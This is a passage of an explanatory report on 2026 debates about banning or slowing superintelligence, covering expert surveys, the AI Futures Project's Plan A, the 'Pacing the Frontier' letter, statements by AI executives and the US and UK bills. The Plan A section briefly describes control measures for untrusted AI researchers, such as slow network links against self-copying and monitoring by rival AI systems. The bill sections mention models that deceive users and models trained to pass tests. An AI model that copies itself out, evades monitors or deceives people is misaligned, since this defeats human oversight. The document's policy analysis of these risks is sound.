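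People who work on national security are also worried, but they do not agree on a remedy. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and specialists between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. The median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within fifty years below 1%. Scher and colleagues' argument for a halt starts from a 10% risk of extinction, a premise most of these respondents would reject.

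They might still support strict limits, because many of them would tolerate very little risk. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how likely it was that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions, 61% put the danger at or above their limit. That figure includes the 16% whose two answers fell in the same range, so only 45% clearly put the danger above their limit. About a quarter of those who answered the question about acceptable risk were too uncertain to name a limit.

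54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China. This could be a reason to seek an agreement or to doubt that one would last. In their written answers, some respondents wanted to concentrate on winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable.

The survey probably overstates concern about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents through professional contacts and recommendations, and warn that people who already consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, supported the project. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey didn't measure how Chinese officials see the danger, although China would have half the votes on the treaty's first executive council.

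## Proposals to slow AI development instead of banning superintelligence

MIRI's treaty would largely stop general-purpose AI from improving. Many people who fear superintelligence would rather let AI improve at a speed that safety research can match, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to say so in public. None of them called for a ban, so a slowdown seems to have wider support than a ban among the people who build these systems. Some wanted governments to develop tools for slowing AI later, some wanted companies to go more slowly now, and some would accept a temporary stop.

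A slowdown would delay all the most capable general-purpose systems, while a ban on superintelligence could leave companies free to improve less capable systems as fast as they liked. An expert could therefore accept a ban but reject a slowdown, so pollsters would have to ask about each separately.

### The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It sets out Plan A, a year-by-year account of what they think governments should do. In their scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without government intervention, and Plan A delays it until 2040. The team recommends the plan but puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 5 to 20%.

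The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China that neither could secretly break. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Other countries would join later in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Each country would regulate its own companies, so the plan needs no world regulator and should worry Ball less than a global monopoly would.

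The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% could still use them to train a dangerous system, but slowly. A job that would keep every chip busy for two months would take the hidden ones

2 / 0.015 ≈ 133 months,

or about 11 years. This is only a rough illustration, since better algorithms would shorten the time. The team's own calculation also gives a covert project more than a decade before it could bring a decisive advantage.

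Under Plan A, AI development would continue up to a ceiling on capability, which both governments would raise at the same rate. Companies could train and sell any AI below the ceiling, but Axios' *First look* quotes Kokotajlo as saying they should be open about "everything but the model weights". Governments would prohibit companies from letting AI rapidly improve itself. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. Plan A is therefore a slowdown that includes a prohibition and a pause, and Semafor describes the whole proposal as a temporary pause.

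During the pause, millions or even billions of copies of these expert-level systems would do research, much of it on alignment. At first nobody would trust them. Their developers would keep them in data centres with network connections so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and AI systems from rival companies and countries would monitor everything they did. This is control in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's sense, applied to systems it might still be able to contain. Researchers would use the work to build AI they could trust more, which would help them with the next step. Once researchers were very sure their systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give those systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, while people continued to run everyday policy. Superintelligence would come after that. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could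 go on indefinitely.

People might not experience this as slow. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year for part of the 2030s, and Alexander hopes for cures for cancer by 2035. People who oppose MIRI's treaty because it would fail to save patients have less reason to oppose this slowdown. But by 2036 only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work, and the rest live on a state dividend. Some signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a prohibition because they feared workers would come to depend on handouts.

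### Why not wait longer?

Alexander gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and he says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would keep improving until somebody could train a dangerous system on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would accumulate while people waited for AI that might prevent them.

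If the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, the race would resume with far more computing power. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States and China each to be able to destroy the other's new chips if that happens. One method is a remote switch that the rival controls. Another is to build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that neither government would have to bomb the other's territory.

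*AI 2040* also describes a much longer halt, Plan S, which its supporters hope would gain more than 25 years. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". He also signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition, so his work on a slowdown doesn't show that he rejects a ban. He recommends the slowdown he thinks governments might be able to carry out.

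One reader told Kokotajlo that Plan A would fail because it lets researchers publish. The reader argued that audits of large data centres would not help if somebody found an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that forbidding researchers to discuss ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to stricter limits if governments became willing to impose them. MIRI's treaty would ban publishing some research that Plan A would require companies to publish.

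Another reader thought alignment might be as far beyond today's researchers as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. This reader wanted a halt long enough to raise human intelligence, by genetic or other means, so that wiser people could make the decision about superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought raising intelligence across the whole population would probably take more than 60 years, and he pointed out that smarter people might race faster.

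### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request is for the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

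The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they called for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness helped attract signatures, because people who think it is too early to slow down can still want governments to be able to slow AI development. MIRI's argument for an "off switch" relies on the same reasoning.

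The open letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, as Willison noted. They included Amodei, Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatories by company from the first evening.

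| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In total, that is about 4% of the staff. The employee figures presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers is probably higher. As with the 2025 statement, the organisers gave opponents no way to register disagreement, so nobody knows how many of the other employees disagreed and how many had not seen the letter.

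Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said that its research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so its endorsement doesn't show that it would accept a stronger request.

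Dean Ball, who had opposed the 2025 statement and was OpenAI's head of strategic futures by July, also signed. He wrote that he did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people had to coordinate to slow down to survive. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought that governments might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and looked forward to many superintelligences living alongside people. All four signed the request for tools, but they would probably disagree about whether to use them.

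Nate Soares, who has signed a call for prohibition, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that it opened with AI's potential benefits and suggested that security measures and oversight could contain systems that improve themselves. He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

Anthropic had caused similar confusion in June, when it said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. Axios described this as the first explicit call by a leading laboratory for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Amadori and his colleagues at ControlAI replied with *Anthropic did not call for a pause*. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic had asked for the mechanism but had not asked anyone to use it.

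### Amodei's essay and the replies

In a letter on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later, and shortly after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei went further than the July letter in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes its central demand, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." At the start of the year, by contrast, he had called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, fundamentally untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that AI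 was helping to improve itself.

He proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. Next, the leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development. Finally, governments would extend the coordination to the rest of the world, including authoritarian states. Outlook India stresses that he was not asking for a moratorium. The first step would not slow development by itself, but it would help companies trust each other's promises in the second.

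Sam Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, but Altman saw no need to wait for them, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, wrote only "Dario is right" and did not say what his own company would do.

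Demis Hassabis said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle, and connected it with Google DeepMind's own call for an industry standards body. In January, he had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, the Labour peer Philip Hunt recalls in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would meet that condition by themselves, and concluded that governments had to act. Hassabis could consistently hold both views, because a standards body might be one way to meet his condition.

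Mark Zuckerberg was the main dissenter among the company heads. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But according to his colleague Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg has also asked all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. Research would slow down if they all did so. Kokotajlo wants governments to impose something similar, for instance by reserving 80% of computing power for customers.

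### Common limits and Meta's change of tone

By November the discussion had moved from the speed of AI development to limits on capability. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei defended the company's commitment to match the pace of training and releases to the state of safety, according to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026). On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all developers commit to not crossing common capability limits until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people.

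Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI's later proposal also uses. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, the cross-entropy loss, so

perplexity = e^loss.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.5. GPT-4's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) was therefore about the same as in a choice among 2.5 equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they will be.

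Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. As Exame points out, training after the initial stage can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company might respect the limit and still build a much stronger model. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures. No company had agreed to a limit when he published. If the other companies did agree, and the milestone could not be reached, the result would resemble a conditional prohibition, except that any company could abandon it without breaking a law.

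On the same day, Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, published his own warning that superintelligence was arriving and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestricted self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes his complaint about "lazy" thinking in the industry, meaning the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. Tegmark attributes the same belief to the camp that wants to race.

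Wang named no policy, though his argument could easily have led to a ban. He said that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path", and The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on it. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his post from the next day, in which he added that the path was "not inevitable". He also rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Plan A ends with a partial handover, so someone who agrees with Wang about the danger could still object to that outcome.

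### What each of them endorsed

| Who | When in 2026 | What they endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January | A pause, if other companies and countries joined |
| Anthropic | June | Having the option of a slowdown or pause |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | July | Tools for a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | July | A slowdown to 2040 that includes a pause |
| Amodei | September | A coordinated slowdown |
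| Altman | September and November | A slowdown in principle, then common limits |
| Musk | September | Amodei's argument, with no policy of his own |
| Hassabis | September | The general direction of Amodei's essay |
| Zuckerberg | September | No industry-wide slowdown |
| Pachocki | November | A stop at common limits until monitoring improves |
| Wang | November | A change of course, with no policy |

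Nobody in the table called for a ban on superintelligence in these statements. More of them endorsed tools or a slowdown in principle than endorsed a stop, and Hassabis would stop only if others did. Most of them run or work for companies that intend to build superintelligence, so the table is weak evidence of what independent experts prefer. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, only 34% of researchers wanted slower progress. The survey came before the events that influenced Amodei, but it is still a reason not to assume that the field shares the views of a few executives.

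Several critics think that the executives' support is self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked everyone to slow down, the company was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, similarly notes that a pause would stop competitors while Anthropic kept earning billions in revenue. This suspicion fits Amodei better than Altman or Musk, whose companies would be stuck behind Anthropic. But all three could gain from rules that newcomers found hard to meet, and all would save money if nobody had to pay for the next, larger training run.

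AI companies also have financial reasons to oppose a slowdown. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and an executive who promises slower progress before a share sale risks frightening investors. Karpf sensibly concludes that, whatever Amodei's motives, the companies should not set the speed if slowing down is right.

### Would slowing down reduce the risk?

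Andrea Miotti rejects these proposals. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he wrote that simply slowing down the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". In his view, a superintelligence that nobody can control is as deadly in 2040 as in 2030. Supporters of a slowdown reply that a superintelligence built in 2040 might differ from one built in 2030, because researchers would have had ten more years to learn how to align it and governments ten more years to learn how to supervise it.

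A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let *a* be the chance that, in a given year, researchers find an alignment method that works on superintelligence and every developer adopts it. Suppose that *a* is constant, and that superintelligence without such a method kills everyone. The chance that researchers still have no such method after *n* years is then (1 − *a*)ⁿ. Counting from 2026, researchers have four years if developers race and fourteen under Plan A.

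| Yearly chance of success | No method by 2030 | No method by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 4% |
| 5% | 81% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 98% | 93% |

Ten more years remove most of the danger if the top row is right, but they hardly matter if the bottom row is, and in that case Miotti is nearly right. Even a century would then leave a 61% chance of having no method, so anyone who believes the bottom row should want a ban that lasts for generations. In the middle row, a slowdown saves many lives in expectation but still ends in extinction about half the time, which is a reason to prefer a halt until somebody has a method.

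Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but he isn't sure a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only people did the research. He hopes for help from the AI researchers that Plan A would create in the 2030s, which would raise *a* well above its present level. MIRI's treaty would give up most of that help by keeping AI weaker, but it would avoid the danger of building millions of expert-level systems before anyone can trust them. Supporters of the two plans therefore disagree about control as well as alignment. Such systems would help greatly if people could control them, but if not, Plan A's pause would come too late.

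Miotti's objection is strongest against a slowdown that has a fixed end date or that companies can abandon. It is weaker against Plan A, because the pause would continue if alignment was still unsolved in 2040. Plan A also addresses his worry that another developer would go ahead without the solution to alignment, at least if the audits work. Amodei's plan includes nothing comparable until its third step, and Pachocki's includes nothing comparable if a company refuses to join.

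Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt, so they could accept his estimate and still reject his plan. In most of Bostrom's models, the best delay is under ten years, so he might think Plan A already waits slightly too long.

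The time could also help institutions, even if alignment turns out to be hard. Inspectors need a year or two to develop monitoring equipment, and diplomats need longer to negotiate a treaty. In response to the July letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification methods. A government that wanted a ban would need the same methods. Miotti would probably answer that "pacing" lets companies look responsible while they avoid a law. He may be right, but supporters of a ban still have a reason to back the verification methods, even if they distrust the people asking for them.

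### Pledges that depend on other people

Nearly everyone who wants a slowdown says that no company can slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. If a company slows down while its rivals race, it loses customers and the world is hardly safer. If its rivals slow down, it can win by continuing. The companies therefore keep racing, although they might all prefer to slow down together.

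Tegmark suggested a conditional pledge for signatures, and one proposal extends the idea to stopping work. Researchers would promise to stop work on the most capable systems only if enough others did the same. Suppose 1,000 researchers build the leading models. One hundred of them would stop if at least 100 people stopped in total, another 200 if at least 300 did, and another 300 if at least 700 did. An organiser with these promises could ask the first two groups, 300 people in total, to stop together. The third group would keep working, because even with them the total would be 600, short of the 700 they require.

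If the organiser persuaded 100 more people to pledge on the same terms as the last group, the total would reach 700 and all of them would stop, so 100 extra pledges would add 400 people to the number stopping. The campaign can therefore look like a failure until shortly before it succeeds. It can also fail completely if people name numbers that are slightly too high, so it would help for the organiser to publish the running totals.

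Stopping work is a much greater sacrifice than signing a statement, and the people most willing to do it are probably the most worried about safety. If they all left one company, its models might be less safe and only slightly delayed. A better pledge would count researchers at each company separately and take effect only when enough people at every leading laboratory had joined. These would have to include the Chinese laboratories, whose staff may face greater risks by joining.

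Automation also weakens the pledge. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, and a company that needs fewer researchers is harmed less by losing them. The July signatories expect AI research to be largely automated, perhaps soon. If they are right, researchers who want to use their labour as leverage should do so before then.

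## Bills to ban superintelligence and what voters say

None of the company leaders who wanted a slowdown asked governments to outlaw superintelligence, but in September 2026 American and British politicians introduced bills to do so. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel took the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the British Parliament. The signatories of the 2025 statement had agreed on one sentence. Legislators also have to decide which systems are illegal, who judges them and how to punish offenders, and experts who supported the statement may disagree with those decisions.

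### The American bill

On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, announced two separate measures, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they were describing superintelligence differently. The earlier wording is in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording is in their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

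| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Weaker systems | Included if somebody could easily modify them to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Or, regardless of level | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Could destroy or disempower humanity |

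The first version would outlaw AGI as well as superintelligence, because it covers systems that only match people. An expert who wants AGI to work on medicine or alignment, but nothing more capable, could accept the second version and reject the first. Even the second is much stricter than the 2025 statement, whose preamble covers only AI that is superior at essentially all cognitive tasks. The sponsors also don't specify whose performance AI would be measured against. If it is the average adult's, the ban might already cover today's leading models. Dean Ball had warned that many plausible definitions would cover systems that are not inherently dangerous.

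The definition in the last row of the table avoids some of this trouble, since a system could meet it without being better than people at most things. But like the similar definition in MIRI's draft treaty, it relies on a decisive test that nobody can safely run.

The ban would also cover systems that show certain warning signs, called "precursor characteristics." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A regulator could test for some of these without first defining intelligence. But current models already lie to their users at times, so a literal ban on the capacity to deceive would take most chatbots off the market. The regulator would still have to decide how much deception to allow.

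The pause would apply to less capable systems than the ban would. Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules. After that, they would submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. Casar stressed that the pause would not cover all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The pause's effect depends on which systems count as "advanced", a term he and Sanders do not define in their summary. One possible threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. That is ten times the maximum in MIRI's treaty.

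The pause has no fixed length either. A president who opposed it could appoint a secretary who would write weak rules within months, while one who supported it could let the department take years to write them. How long the pause lasted would therefore depend on politics at least as much as on progress in safety research.

### Two measures in one vote

An expert may well support only the bill's ban or only its pause. The 2025 statement's organisers described its typical signatory as someone who wants controllable tools but no general slowdown. Such a person could support the ban and oppose the pause, which would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom's position is nearly the reverse, because he often favours a short pause and a permanent ban would defeat its purpose.

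Even some people who want a prohibition now object to a permanent one. Sanders and Casar's bill includes neither of the 2025 statement's conditions for lifting a prohibition, so its ban would last until Congress repealed it. Several safety researchers had refused to sign the campaigners' private statement because they took the proposed ban to be permanent. Ball would mind permanence less, but the bill also sets up the kind of licensing department he distrusts.

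The sponsors argue that the pause only holds companies to their own promises. In their announcement, they note that Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The comparison is fair for a company whose safeguards have failed, but the bill would stop every developer of advanced AI, including those with adequate safeguards, until the department was ready.

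Violating the ban or the pause could bring up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

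### Who supports the American bill

Some employees at AI companies endorsed the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. He called a ban on developing superintelligence a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

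Both men were talking about superintelligence, and neither mentioned the pause in the remarks the newspaper printed. Scholz's phrase fits a long temporary prohibition at least as well as a permanent one. They may like every clause of the bill, or just one enough to accept the rest. The endorsements show that some insiders accept the bill, but they are almost no evidence of how many do.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group worried about superintelligence, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to end reckless competition. He seems to disagree with Sanders more about the means and the order of steps than about the danger.

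The bill would start an American pause without waiting for an international agreement, which is probably its most divisive feature among people who fear superintelligence. It would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hold others back. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause on those terms. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who would accept a binding law but expects China to overtake the United States.

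Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports a pause by one country, because Reagan did not give up American missiles before negotiating. Almost nobody in the 2025 LessWrong poll favoured a pause by one country. A defender of the bill could argue that a country that has already stopped is more believable when it asks others to stop, although it has less to offer in exchange.

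Experts might agree more readily about automated AI research. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar thought it critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Most of the leading researchers interviewed about automated AI research considered it a grave risk, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools to slow it, but nobody had asked either group about a criminal law.

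### Its chances in Congress

The sponsors introduced the bill in a Republican-controlled Congress, where it was unlikely to pass. If it has not passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and they would have to reintroduce it. They want it to be a top priority if Democrats win both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections.

Even a Democratic majority would not be enough to pass the bill. Most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. The day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. Since no plausible midterm result gives Democrats two thirds of the Senate, the full bill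 has little chance before his term ends in January 2029 unless he or many Republicans change their minds. They might, given that Sanders appeared at an AI conference that September alongside Steve Bannon, who had signed the 2025 statement.

### The British bill

Sobel's bill, which Andrea Miotti's group ControlAI drew up, defines superintelligence without comparing machines with people. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines it as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, subvert or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A court would have to decide whether a machine could defeat the state, again without being able to test it. The definition could also cover a specialised hacking system that did nothing else well, if it could cripple the police.

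ControlAI does not rely on that definition alone. The draft also regulates three sorts of precursor, and the minister could add others.

| Precursor | What the draft names | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against improving them |
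| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Forbidden |

The draft monitors computing power but, unlike MIRI's treaty, sets no maximum. It relies more on restricting certain skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the restricted behaviour, and watch for other abilities that might carry over. A developer who deliberately made a system materially better at one of these skills would commit the main offence, even if the system was nowhere near superintelligence. An AI agent that could run a profitable online shop by itself and spend the profits on more computers might well have the skill of acquiring money. Many companies are trying to build agents like that, so Jerry Kaplan's complaint that a ban would reach ordinary products has some merit against this bill.

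The draft would ban AI systems from carrying out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each material stage. A model could therefore still write code for engineers who direct it. But the agents that Chen and colleagues used to correct alignment failures chose their own methods, and a program rather than a person approved their plans. Under the draft, that experiment would probably be a crime in Britain. The draft also rules out the defence that work on superintelligence was meant to produce benefits.

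Supporters of a ban can reply that a system able to improve its successor's alignment could improve its successor's abilities in much the same way. They could also say that researchers need only approve each stage, though the researchers would then lose much of the speed that makes the agents attractive. Experts who fear runaway self-improvement will probably like the clause for the same reason that others reject it. Daniel Kokotajlo would also stop AI from rapidly improving itself, but his plan for 2040 depends on vast numbers of AI researchers working on alignment during the pause.

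### Punishment, inspection and territory

Individuals could go to prison for life for building a superintelligence or for automating AI research, a harsher sentence than the American bill's 20 years. Companies would get off more lightly than under the "corporate death penalty". The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion a year, that is

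0.10 × £20 billion = £2 billion,

plus up to

0.05 × £20 billion / 365 ≈ £2.7 million a day.

A company that expected superintelligence to earn trillions might treat £2 billion as a business expense. Losing its models would be harder to recover from. On conviction, the court would order the company to forfeit the weights, code and hardware involved, and would normally have them destroyed.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the developer watching. The developer could not keep a record of the tests, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them. If a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the minister could also order a company to stop an activity for six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. People who fear superintelligence would want that power to exist before it was needed, but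 giving it to a single minister would concern anyone who shares Ball's fear of concentrated power.

The law would apply only to work done at least partly in the United Kingdom. Researchers in London who organised a training run in an American data centre could be guilty, because they did a substantial part of the organising in Britain. A company that moved the whole project to California would be outside the law. ControlAI therefore treats the domestic ban as a first step. The government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold at least one ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year, and rehearse its response to a superintelligence every six months. As in the American bill, the ban would end only if legislators repealed it.

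ControlAI published the UK bill on 7 September (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Sobel was due to present it the next day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on risks to national security. Without government support, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass because Parliament has so little time for them (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

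MPs often introduce these bills to draw attention to a problem, and Sobel seems to have done so here. He wrote in PoliticsHome that the bill would compel the government to reckon with the threat, and that AI safety should be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. These parliamentarians are not AI experts, and they do not necessarily all support a ban, since licences or compulsory testing could also satisfy the call.

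### What the polls asked

Politicians may take more notice of voters than of researchers, and both campaigners and companies can find a poll that supports their position. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults for its October 2025 poll. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation politically close to Sanders and Casar, polled on their bill in September. CBS News and Politico, which also ran polls, are news organisations with no policy of their own to promote.

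| Pollster | What respondents had to decide | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | When, if ever, anybody should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| AI Policy Institute | Safe deployment or an outright ban | More preferred safe deployment |
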